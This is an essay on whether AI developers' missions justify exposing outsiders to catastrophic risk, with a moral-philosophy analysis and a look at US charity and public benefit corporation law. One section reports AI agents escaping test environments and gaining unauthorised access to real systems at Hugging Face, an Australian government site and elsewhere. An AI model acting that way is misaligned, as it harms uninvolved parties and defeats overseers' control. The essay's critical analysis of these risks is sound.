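# Can an AI developer's mission justify exposing outsiders to risk?

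## What do AI developers say justifies the risk?

Frontier AI developers train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The heads of some of these companies say openly that the technology could end in catastrophe, but that their company's mission, such as making advanced AI benefit humanity, is a reason to build it anyway. Almost everyone who would suffer in such a catastrophe has no part in that decision.

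Imposing a risk on someone means raising their chance of harm, whether or not harm follows. A driver who runs a red light imposes a risk on a pedestrian at the crossing even if the pedestrian is unhurt. A third party, or outsider, is someone who bears a developer's risks without being its owner, employee, investor or customer, or who bears them in a way that no contract with the developer covers. The developers' many customers can therefore be outsiders too, because a chatbot subscription does not address the subscriber's chance of dying in an accident with a later model. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nearly everyone alive is an outsider with respect to that risk.

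### The missions

OpenAI's 2018 Charter describes the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The current mission statement is nearly identical but omits the definition. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company. The Charter still includes the phrase "safe and beneficial AGI" in the line after the mission.

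Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says the company's mission is to ensure "that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Anthropic acknowledges that it is in a "peculiar position" because it is developing AI while believing that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history. It denies that this is a contradiction and calls it "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

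Google DeepMind says it aims to build AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, says it aims to understand the universe. Musk has also presented this aim as a safety strategy, arguing that an AI trying to understand the universe would find humans too interesting to destroy.

The OpenAI and Anthropic missions, as written, describe an outcome for the world and don't mention a product. Under its Charter, OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others reach that outcome. So such a mission doesn't by itself require a company to train frontier models. The companies need a further argument for doing so, and their history shows where it came from.

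### Three companies and their distrust

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, a year after Google bought DeepMind. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email became public years later in litigation between the two men.

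The next split came inside OpenAI, when Dario Amodei, who had overseen research there, left with six other employees, including his sister Daniela, and started Anthropic in 2021. According to CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*, they wanted a different approach to developing safer AI. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023 after accusing OpenAI of giving up its original purpose for profit.

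In each case the founders judged that an existing developer could not be relied on, so they started another. Anyone who believes they are more careful than the people now in the lead can reason this way, even if they are wrong. Altman has since made this point himself. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that whoever claims to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else", according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, a fuller account in Chinese, reports that he added that one must reject this logic even when it works in one's own favour.

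### The mission argument

Put in order, the reasoning runs as follows. Beside each step stands the question that tests it.

| Step | Claim | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Powerful AI is coming, whatever any single developer does. | Does it matter that someone else would build it anyway? |
| 2 | It is dangerous, possibly to everyone. | How can outsiders test a claim that the risk is acceptable? |
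| 3 | A careful developer at the frontier makes the outcome better than it would be without one. | Who can hold a developer to its mission in law? |
| 4 | A developer can be at the frontier only by building frontier models. | What do the organisation and its staff answer for? |
| 5a | So the careful developer may build them. | When does exposing someone to a risk wrong them? Can expected benefits justify a chance of catastrophe? Can the public consent to the risk? How do other fields justify endangering outsiders? |
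| 5b | Perhaps it even ought to. | Does a mission create duties that outweigh the claims of outsiders? |

The argument can work even if the danger is large, provided it is smaller with the careful developer than without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that rivals on their own would bring a 12% chance of catastrophe. If the careful developer joins in, its research and example cut the risk from rivals to 7%, while its own models add 3%. The total falls to 10%, which lowers everyone's risk by two percentage points. The developer's marginal risk, meaning the change in total risk caused by its taking part, is therefore negative.

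But the developer's own models also carry a 3% chance of catastrophe, which would be zero had it stayed out. Steps 1 to 4 are claims of fact or forecast, and a person could accept them all and still deny that the better total permits the developer to create its own 3% risk. Step 5 needs a moral principle under which the better total does permit this, and much of the philosophical dispute is about whether such a principle exists.

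Amodei's version of the argument has changed over 2026, though its core has stayed the same. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) called the passage to powerful AI "inevitable", whereas the constitution of the same month had only said "if". In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that not building the technology deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic had tried to avoid both through what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a company that builds carefully and still makes money pushes its competitors to compete on safety. He conceded in the September essay that this was no longer enough and that developers must improve their models more slowly.

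There is some evidence for the race to the top. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recounts that after Anthropic committed in the September essay to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, Altman announced that OpenAI would do the same. But step 3 needs much more than one promise following another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it.

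Anthropic says in a draft of its IPO prospectus that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is "inherent to remaining at the frontier", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Ten days after Amodei's essay on slowing down, the company released a new version of its Opus model. It says about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. That figure leaves out staff time, and safety research may need less computing than training does, so it is less damning than it looks. But it does suggest that a careful developer uses most of its research computing for the same work as a careless one.

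Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gave an unsympathetic summary of the mission argument. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes Coxon as writing that Anthropic's leaders "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Apart from its tone, this summary matches steps 1 to 5 of the argument.

### How large insiders think the risk is

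At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. After Coxon's resignation, Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He rated the risk from existing models as low. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* says the 10% figure is his personal view and that Anthropic has not adopted it.

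A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year for every person alive. But that figure covers AI from all developers, so it does not measure how much risk Anthropic adds or removes.

In 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at between 10% and 25%. In September 2025, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, as Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports. That figure covers severe misuse and the destabilising of societies as well as threats to human existence, so it does not measure the same thing as Hubinger's. A year later he declined to give a number. In an interview that NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* summarises, he said there was some chance of things going wrong, "not all that high", and that a single percentage makes the matter sound like a roll of the dice. He said the chance is very low on the right path and could be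 higher than 10% on the wrong one. He thought going too slowly was itself a wrong path, because it would leave the wrong people in charge. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the same case at greater length. He writes that builders and governments can change the size of the risk, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

This is a sensible way to think for someone choosing the path, but an outsider also faces the risk that others will choose the bad one. Suppose the good path carries a 2% chance of catastrophe and the bad one 40%, and there is a 75% chance that developers and governments take the good one. A person with no say in the choice then faces an 11.5% chance of catastrophe.

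Anthropic's published prospectus says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it run with a high degree of autonomy, but gives no probability. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages on risks among the filing's 335, and notes that the company presents the share sale as a step towards reducing those risks. The draft that Reuters saw says that the company's development of highly advanced models "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm". By the definition above, Anthropic is saying in a legal document that it may be imposing a risk.

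On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman as saying that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei promised to slow down as much as necessary to make each new release safe. Altman went further in principle, arguing that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that competition is no reason for rash decisions (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026).

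Altman cannot have meant his standard literally, because nobody can show that the chance is nil, and frontier development would have to stop at once. His working rule in the same speech was that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control, and a strong case can still be wrong. The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reports that he also told the Council the industry must not accept "too much technological risk" on the grounds that the benefits seem too great to slow down, though he did not say how much is too much. This still shifts the emphasis from 2023, when OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* acknowledged "serious risk" but said the upside was so great that the company thought it neither possible nor desirable to stop AGI for good.

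Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who spoke before Altman, disputed the companies' claim that they would slow down if they could. "They can," he said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, where he called the race "the product of choices".

### Incidents that have already reached outsiders

Third parties already bear some of the risks that AI developers take. In July 2026 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the company had used AI to defend itself. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* adds that this was a Chinese model, which the company chose because it had fewer restrictions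 than comparable American tools. On the day of the Council meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached public and non-public files.

Anthropic has had similar incidents. In July it disclosed that Claude models had three times reached the internet from test environments run by outside firms and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*, the company said that it had deliberately run the models without their normal cybersecurity safeguards to test them, and that the environments were misconfigured. Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test.

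These harms are far less severe than extinction, but they bear on the mission argument because they came from testing a model for dangerous abilities with its safeguards off. One would expect a careful developer to do such testing, yet here it put outsiders at risk. Hugging Face and the Australian government had no part in designing the tests. Any benefit from what the developers learned went first to the developers and later, if at all, to the public, while the victims had to deal with intruders immediately.

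### The case that the danger is exaggerated

Many people think talk of extinction is overblown or self-serving. Donald Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", though he told the UN General Assembly that AI would need close watching. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or build new global institutions around it.

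A better argument than "hoax" is that no AI system has ever caused a catastrophe of this kind, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate. Hubinger's 10% is one expert's degree of belief about machines that do not exist yet, and Amodei's retreat from figures could even count as an admission that they were never worth much. Alberto allows that the incidents of 2026 may show either autonomous behaviour by an uncontrollable technology or "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". Anthropic's misconfigured test environments fit the second explanation well, and remedies for negligence already exist.

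A developer that warns its product might overpower humanity is also advertising how powerful the product is. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that some in Silicon Valley think Amodei overstates the risks to boost Anthropic's reputation and business. He replies that his concerns are genuine and that people can already verify some of the company's claims. Some readers took the September essay for a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. The risks listed in the prospectus are also weaker evidence of the company's concern than they seem. Jay Ritter, an expert on IPOs, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, and a company that has warned its investors is harder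 for them to sue.

If the benefits of AI are real, slowing its development would also lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero can fairly ask how many such deaths society should accept in order to slow down.

The charge of self-interest is the weakest part of this criticism. A warning can be both profitable and true, and governments that want growth have interests too. Some of the statements are also poor advertising, since few companies would want their head of alignment to tell the public that they have no plan for the central problem. According to Reuters, few if any listed companies have ever warned investors of possible human extinction, so ordinary legal caution does not fully explain the warning in the prospectus. Bengio, who sells no frontier model, told the Council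 that he understood why people suspected a marketing stunt, but that many independent experts had validated the dangerous behaviour. The criticism of the numbers is much stronger. The evidence shows AI agents acting against instructions and getting into real systems, but it does not establish whether the chance of extinction is 10%, 1% or far less.

If the sceptics are right, step 2 of the mission argument fails, and a developer hardly needs the argument. It could answer for its products as other manufacturers do, by testing them and paying for the damage, though it could no longer claim that the world needs a careful company at the frontier to avert disaster. Some developers may be able to take that position, but Anthropic cannot, given what it told investors, and neither can Altman, given what he told the Security Council. A developer that believes its work endangers people can still do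 wrong even if the danger turns out not to exist, just as someone does wrong by pointing a gun they believe is loaded at a stranger and pulling the trigger, even if the chamber is empty.

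## Does a mission create duties that outweigh the claims of outsiders?

The mission argument ends with the claim that a careful developer may, and perhaps ought to, build frontier models. This duty might depend only on the outcome, and then anyone else who could bring about the same outcome would share it. But people who work for a cause often believe they have a more personal duty, because they have committed themselves to the cause, others rely on them, and giving up would be a betrayal. If a mission creates this kind of duty for a developer, the developer can weigh it against the complaints of the people the developer endangers.

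Philosophers call a duty of this kind a special obligation, which someone has towards particular people or purposes because of a promise, role or relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts it with natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone, such as the duty to warn a stranger at a bar that her drink is poisoned. If you can either do a friend some good or do a stranger slightly more, a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, must favour the stranger unless side effects make helping the friend better overall. Most people think the friendship also matters in itself.

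### Where special obligations come from

The least disputed source of such duties is a voluntary undertaking, such as a promise or a contract. Voluntarists think it is the only source, and the encyclopedia illustrates their view with a book club. Suppose your neighbours start one, declare everyone on the west side of town a member and require members to attend. Even though the club is harmless and its aims are good, you have no duty to go, because other people can't give you duties by calling you a member.

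Other philosophers think that roles can bind even people who never chose them. Michael Hardimon takes a role to be a set of rights and duties that an institution attaches to a social function, as with parents, citizens and many occupations. To exclude evil roles, he adds that an unchosen role binds only if people would accept it on reflection as meaningful, rational or good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which quotes his account, objects that the role's goodness would then explain why it binds, and the imagined acceptance would add nothing. The commandant of a Nazi camp had duties in the sense that others expected him to do certain things, but their expectations gave him no moral reason to do them.

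Samuel Scheffler argues that relationships are another source of duties. In a 1997 article that the encyclopedia summarises, he says that part of valuing a friendship for its own sake is seeing it as a reason to act for the friend. If we have good reason to value friendships in that way, we have good reason to think we owe our friends something extra, even if we never agreed to it.

### To whom would a developer owe its mission?

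A company, like a person, can have special obligations. *The Possibility of Special Duties* (1986) describes these as duties that individuals or groups have because of their identity, their ties or their past. A promise is the source of obligation that best fits a mission, because a developer adopts its mission deliberately and announces it. Founders make commitments to one another, and donors may give money and staff may take jobs because of the company's stated purpose. All of them have grounds for complaint if the company quietly becomes an ordinary business.

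Founders, donors and staff can demand only that the developer pursue an outcome, and others may be the ones to achieve it under OpenAI's own Charter. Their complaints therefore support less than the mission argument needs. A developer that stopped training frontier models and spent its money on safety research, or on persuading governments to act, might fully honor its commitments to its donors. All three groups can also release the developer from whatever it promised them.

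A role is a weaker basis for a special duty. Courts and hospitals existed before any particular judge or doctor, and the wider society has settled what their jobs are for, whereas the companies themselves invented the position of careful frontier developer and then filled it. Relationships are an even weaker basis. Scheffler (1995), in *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, doubts whether common humanity, the only significant tie most strangers have to us, deserves to be called a social bond. Everyone has that tie to everyone else, so it can't single out the developer for a special task.

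OpenAI's Charter says that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A special obligation to everyone is not absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Special Obligations* allows that someone with a very long life could make a promise to every moral being on the planet, and a company can make such a promise by publishing it. But a promise normally gives control to the person who receives it. If a friend promises to repaint your house and you tell him not to, his promise gives him no right to do it anyway. A promise to benefit humanity would likewise give outsiders a reason to expect the company to hear them, and it would be strange if it also gave the company a reason to override them.

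A developer can also have special obligations to the people it endangers. Scheffler lists duties to people one has wronged or harmed alongside duties that arise from promises and duties to benefactors. OpenAI plausibly acquired such a duty to Hugging Face when its agents broke into that company's systems. So a developer that appeals to special obligations has to include the ones it owes to outsiders, which increase with every accident.

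### Why a promise or a role is not enough

In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) uses the example of a contract killer to argue that a promise to wrong another person has no moral force, however sincere. The philosopher Alistair Macleod, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, claims more generally that a voluntary act creates a moral duty only if the act was itself permissible.

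A developer can fairly answer that it promised a good outcome, that it never promised to wrong anyone, and that the danger is a side effect of the means. But then the promise doesn't settle which means it may use. Someone who promises to pay for a friend's operation does not gain a reason to rob a bank. Whether the developer may endanger outsiders to keep its promise depends on whether it may endanger them at all, and citing the promise to show that it may would be circular. A promise can turn something the developer was free to do into something it must do. In the terms of the mission argument, it could take the developer from "may" to "ought", but the developer would first have to establish the "may" without citing the promise.

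Promises have some weight against the general good. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, note that many deontologists, who think that some acts are right or wrong apart from their results, believe you should keep a promise even when breaking it would do more good. McNaughton and Rawling add that the rule against unjust killing is different in kind, because it protects everyone, while the duties of a relationship protect only the people in it. So a developer might be right to keep a promise to its donors when another use of their money would do slightly more good, but it would need a further argument to justify keeping that promise if doing so endangered other people.

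Professional roles seem to support the view that a mission can create duties that outweigh the claims of outsiders. Defence lawyers try to free clients they believe are guilty, and many people think they should. Pogge (2006) describes the idea that in some roles, such as a trustee's, it is appropriate to disregard considerations that would otherwise be weighty and to give great weight to others. Applbaum tests this idea with two imaginary countries. In Badland, everyone pursues their own advantage by manipulating and harming others. In Roland, everyone appoints a trustee to do this for them. One person sells another's worthless painting, for example, while the painting's owner lobbies for a law that lets a client dump poison. The harms are the same in both countries, but the people of Roland think they are virtuous because each faithfully serves someone else. Applbaum concludes that roles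 ordinarily cannot "mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong.

The best reply is that a system of partisan roles can produce good results that no single participant aims at, just as a trial with two committed lawyers may get closer to the truth. Applbaum says anyone who argues this way must describe the mechanism that turns partisan efforts into a good result, and explain why that result makes it permissible for each participant to do their part. In court, the mechanism includes a judge, rules of evidence and appeals, while AI developers have had the "race to the top", which Amodei conceded in September 2026 was no longer enough.

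The second demand is even harder to meet, because the people harmed never took part, whereas a barrister's opponent at least has a barrister too. Even so, some theorists think lawyers should be able to step outside their role when morality requires it. *Misplaced Fidelity*, a review of that debate, describes Postema's proposal of a "recourse role", which includes this option. For a developer, the equivalent would be a readiness to stop development.

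### What outsiders lose when others bind themselves together

Scheffler describes a complaint open to people left out of others' commitments, which he calls the distributive objection. He imagines three people, A, B and C, who have no special ties and owe one another the same. Then A and B join a group whose members must put one another's interests first. Both now give C's interests less priority, although C still owes each of them as much as before. A and B already enjoy belonging to the group, and their new duties to each other seem to give them a second advantage while leaving C worse off. The complaint is stronger if A and B are also richer.

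It makes no difference that A and B joined voluntarily. Their agreement explains why they owe something to each other, but C did not agree to anything. The defender of such ties can say that close relationships are among the greatest goods in life, so morality must let people make the commitments those relationships depend on. Scheffler replies on the objector's behalf that C's interests also count in deciding which commitments are permissible. Scheffler himself thinks both the ties and the objection have real authority, and that ordinary morality contains an unresolved conflict.

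The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more comfortable answer, which W. D. Ross's list of duties suggests. Special obligations may add to what you owe your friends without reducing what you owe strangers. A father who pays for his daughter's piano lessons still gives strangers whatever help he already owed them. This answer works well for benefits but badly for danger, because a developer that cites its commitments to founders, staff and investors to justify a higher risk to strangers gives those strangers less protection than they had before. Founders and investors may also profit from the work, which puts them in the position of the richer A and B.

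### Lazar's argument that ties can outweigh the duty not to kill

In war, soldiers inevitably kill people who have done nothing to lose their right to life. Seth Lazar argues that duties to loved ones can justify some of this killing. He calls these associative duties, meaning special obligations that arise from a valuable relationship. Most philosophers who accept special obligations think instead that they give way when keeping them would seriously harm someone else.

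Lazar, in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, builds the argument from three cases about meteors:

1. A meteor will kill five strangers unless a woman diverts it, in which case it will land on one bystander. Lazar thinks she ought to divert it.
2. Two meteors are falling, one towards five strangers and one towards her daughter, and she has one missile. He thinks she ought to save her daughter.
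3. One meteor is falling towards her daughter, and diverting it will kill one bystander.

If saving the five outweighs not killing the bystander, and saving the daughter outweighs saving the five, then saving the daughter outweighs not killing the bystander. Lazar illustrates this with numbers that he stresses are arbitrary. He gives the reasons against killing the bystander a weight of 1,000, with 100 for her interests and 900 for the wrong of killing her. He gives the reasons for saving the five a weight of 1,050, and those for saving the daughter 1,100. The woman may therefore divert the meteor in the third case, and in his view she must.

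The chain is weaker if she is only permitted to act in the first two cases, because two permissions don't always combine to give a third. In Frances Kamm's example, a man may miss an appointment to rescue a drowning child at great risk to himself, and he may also decline the risky rescue and hit golf balls instead. It does not follow that he may miss the appointment to hit golf balls. Lazar argues that his own cases are not like this, but he is most confident in the version stated entirely in terms of duties.

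In *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"*, Jeff McMahan thinks the argument covers far less than Lazar wants. He points out that the woman only redirects a danger that already exists. If she could stop the meteor only by setting off a bomb that would itself kill the bystander, McMahan thinks most people would say she may not do so, just as doctors may not save five patients by releasing a gas that will kill a sixth. He also thinks the argument is plausible only for the closest ties, such as between parent and child, and that it would not justify killing a bystander to save a neighbour. In *A Reply to McMahan*, Lazar answers that killings differ in how wrong they are, and that associative duties can justify only the less wrongful kinds. He does not discuss the difference between redirecting a danger and creating one.

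Lazar's argument has some promise for a developer. If a tie can justify an act that is certain to kill a bystander, it should more easily justify one with a small chance of doing so. The deaths in an AI catastrophe would also be of the kind that Lazar thinks a tie can justify, because they would be side effects and the developer would gain nothing from the victims' presence. But there are several obstacles to applying the argument to AI.

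Associative duties arise from relationships, such as a parent's with a child. A company has no children, but its engineers do, and an engineer who fears that a reckless rival will kill her child may have a strong reason to act. But other parents have the same kind of reason to protect their children from her company. These duties therefore support both sides, and outsiders hold most of them because there are more outsiders.

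McMahan's point about new dangers also applies. In the invented figures used earlier, the careful developer lowered the total risk but added 3 percentage points of risk from its own models. Those models would not otherwise exist, so the risk they add resembles the bomb more than the diverted meteor. The developer can reply that everyone is still safer overall. That may be a good argument, but it would be just as good for a developer with no special obligations.

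A further difficulty is that, on Lazar's account, soldiers need authority from the people they protect. A soldier mostly defends strangers' families, so he must act on the strangers' reasons rather than his own. Lazar imagines a village that appoints its best fighters to protect everyone, and compares them with a bailiff who collects a debt for a creditor. Without the creditor's authority, Lazar writes, the bailiff "would just be some guy trying to take your car". A developer that says it is protecting everyone's children needs the same authority from their parents, so even this unusually permissive theory does not let it appoint itself.

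### When the beneficiaries are the people at risk

So far the developer has been compared to a lawyer or a soldier, who harms one person for the sake of another. The companies would reject the comparison, because a mission to benefit humanity puts everyone in the favoured group and leaves no C to whom the distributive objection could apply. The better comparison may be a surgeon, who also exposes people to danger for their own good.

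This answer greatly weakens the charge of favouritism, but it works less well when we consider people individually. A woman with an incurable cancer may want the fastest possible progress, while a healthy teenager has more years to lose and can wait longer for the benefits. Some people would refuse a world run largely by machines even if it made them rich. A surgeon has one patient at a time and can find out what that patient wants, but a developer that tries to serve everyone must choose between people whose interests and values conflict. It cannot settle whom to favour by appealing to its loyalty to humanity.

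The surgeon also has the patient's permission. A fiduciary duty is a duty to act loyally for a person or purpose whose affairs someone has entrusted to you, and nobody entrusted humanity's affairs to OpenAI or Anthropic. Whatever the law would enforce, a person who takes charge of someone else's affairs uninvited can acquire moral duties by doing so, but those duties don't bring the powers of a real appointment. If you began managing a stranger's savings unasked, you would owe her honesty and care, but you would have no right to put the money into a risky fund. A company can't make humanity its client by declaring it, just as the neighbours in the book club example couldn't make someone a member that way.

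People have not tacitly entrusted the developers by using their products. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political philosopher A. John Simmons holds that tacit consent requires people to know that the situation calls for consent, what would count as giving or refusing it, and by when. They must also be able to refuse without extreme harm to themselves. Asking a chatbot for a recipe meets none of these conditions for consenting to a risk of extinction. People who have never used a chatbot can't refuse the risk either.

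A developer that acts for people's good without asking them may be accused of paternalism, which usually means overriding or bypassing someone's choice for that person's benefit. The accusation fits a developer that says the benefits to you justify the danger and leaves you no way to decline. It fits less well when the developer's reason is to protect you from a rival, since people may generally defend others from attack without first asking permission. The term is too generous to a developer that acts for money or prestige, because it implies that the developer meant to benefit you.

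Paternalism can be justified, as when doctors operate on an unconscious accident victim who cannot answer and would die if they waited. Developers who think the race leaves no time might claim the same excuse. But the public is conscious and developers speak to it constantly, so they would have to argue that asking takes too long or that people would choose badly. The first argument may be partly true, since no one could get individual consent from eight billion people, and no large project could go ahead if each affected person had a veto. Some public process would have to stand in for individual agreement. The second argument comes close to the belief Altman warned the Security Council about, that one is uniquely trustworthy.

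### The ambulance

An ambulance driver races through a red light with a dying patient in the back. The driver owes the patient a special duty, but running the light endangers the pedestrians at the crossing, who owe the driver nothing and have agreed to nothing. Most people think the driver acts rightly. The driver's role seems to permit endangering outsiders, and the mission argument depends on there being such a role.

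Suppose the patient's husband drives her instead. He has a closer tie to her than any ambulance driver, the medical need is the same, and he wants just as badly to save her. People may forgive him for driving through the same light at the same speed, but few would want every worried husband to have a right to do it. So neither the strength of the tie nor the goodness of the purpose explains why the ambulance driver is allowed to.

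Public rules explain much more. In many countries the law lets emergency vehicles pass red lights if the driver uses lights and sirens and still takes care. The service trains its drivers, someone other than the driver usually decides which calls are urgent, and a driver who hits a pedestrian has to answer for it to people outside the service. The town can also change the rules if too many people are hurt.

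Pedestrians also benefit from fast ambulances. Suppose that in a town of 100,000 people, fast ambulances save 20 lives a year and kill one pedestrian. If these chances fall evenly on everyone, each resident has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being saved each year and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed. Every resident therefore gains ex ante, meaning judged by their prospects before anyone knows who will be hit. Applbaum warns against confusing the claim that a practice does more good than harm overall with the claim that it leaves nobody worse off. The first may be true but justifies little. The second would justify a great deal, but he thinks it is false of the professions he examines. The ambulance case comes close to satisfying the second claim if judged by prospects, although the pedestrian who dies is plainly worse off. He also distinguishes expecting something from consenting to it. Pedestrians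 expect ambulances to speed, but that alone would not make the speeding right, just as expecting burglars does not make burglary right.

Suppose a man paints his van white, fits a siren and adopts the mission of getting every patient to hospital alive. He is sincere, and he may even drive better than the official ambulance crews. He still may not run red lights, because he chose the mission himself and pedestrians have no control over the rules he follows. A frontier developer resembles this man more than it resembles an official driver. If the town has no ambulance service and people are dying, he can object that he never had the chance to meet the conditions under which official drivers work. His sincerity and skill should then count for more, and his first few trips may be excusable. One would still expect him to ask the town for rules at once and to obey them, even if they kept his van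 off the road.

The comparison still understates the risk of AI development in one respect. If a speeding ambulance kills a few people, the town can still punish the driver, compensate the families and change the rules. If the ambulance might destroy the whole town, including the patient, the townspeople could not correct their mistake afterwards, so they would have reason to settle the rules before the first journey.

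A developer can still use its mission to decide what to ask permission for. Once the public has given permission, the mission can turn an option into a duty, just as an ambulance driver on shift may not ignore an urgent call. The mission also gives outsiders an extra ground for complaint if the developer takes risks for revenue, because it told them that the purpose was to benefit them. Similarly, every driver has a duty not to run people over, but if a driver says he drives to save lives, the town has a further reason to object when he speeds without a patient.

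## Who can hold a developer to its mission in law?

A developer can make itself answerable for its mission by writing it into its founding documents, so that its directors have a legal duty to pursue it. US law offers two main ways to do this, the charity and the public benefit corporation. OpenAI has used both, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. How much the duty helps outsiders depends on who can go to court when the directors fail to meet it.

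### Charities and the duty of obedience

Directors of an American charity must manage it carefully and must not use it for their own gain. They also have a duty of obedience, which requires them to pursue the purpose in the charity's founding documents. If the directors of a dog shelter decide that mosquito nets do more good, they can't simply spend the shelter's money on nets. Some lawyers treat obedience as part of the duty of loyalty. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between the state and OpenAI, doesn't use the word "obedience", but it imposes nearly the same duty by requiring the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission".

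Shareholders can sue the directors of an ordinary company, but a charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too large or vague a group to sue. State law therefore makes the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, mainly responsible for enforcing a charity's mission. In California, the attorney general supervises charities and protects their assets. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. For OpenAI, those are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

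Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, thus legally represents humanity in OpenAI's affairs, but only the voters of Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect her. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made his agreement with OpenAI on behalf of the people of California. Its terms include keeping the company's headquarters in the state, and its preamble emphasizes jobs and tax revenue. Someone in Nairobi who fears OpenAI's next model can write to either office but can't make it act.

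### What Delaware law asks of a public benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the specific public benefit named in the company's charter, and "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct". That last group surely includes anyone a runaway model might kill.

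But the statute also provides that directors owe no duty to a person just because the company's conduct affects them or because they would gain from the public benefit. Directors must weigh outsiders' interests, but they don't owe that duty to the outsiders. Similarly, if you promise your employer to be polite to customers, the customers benefit, but only your employer can hold you to the promise.

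Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. Together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion before its flotation, so $2 million would buy little more than a millionth of the company. A group of worried outsiders could raise that much. However, Delaware generally requires people who sue on a company's behalf to have owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision, so buying shares after an accident would be too late. The $2 million alternative does not apply to unlisted companies. OpenAI was still unlisted in May 2026, when CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* gave its value as $852 billion, and 2% of that is about $17 billion.

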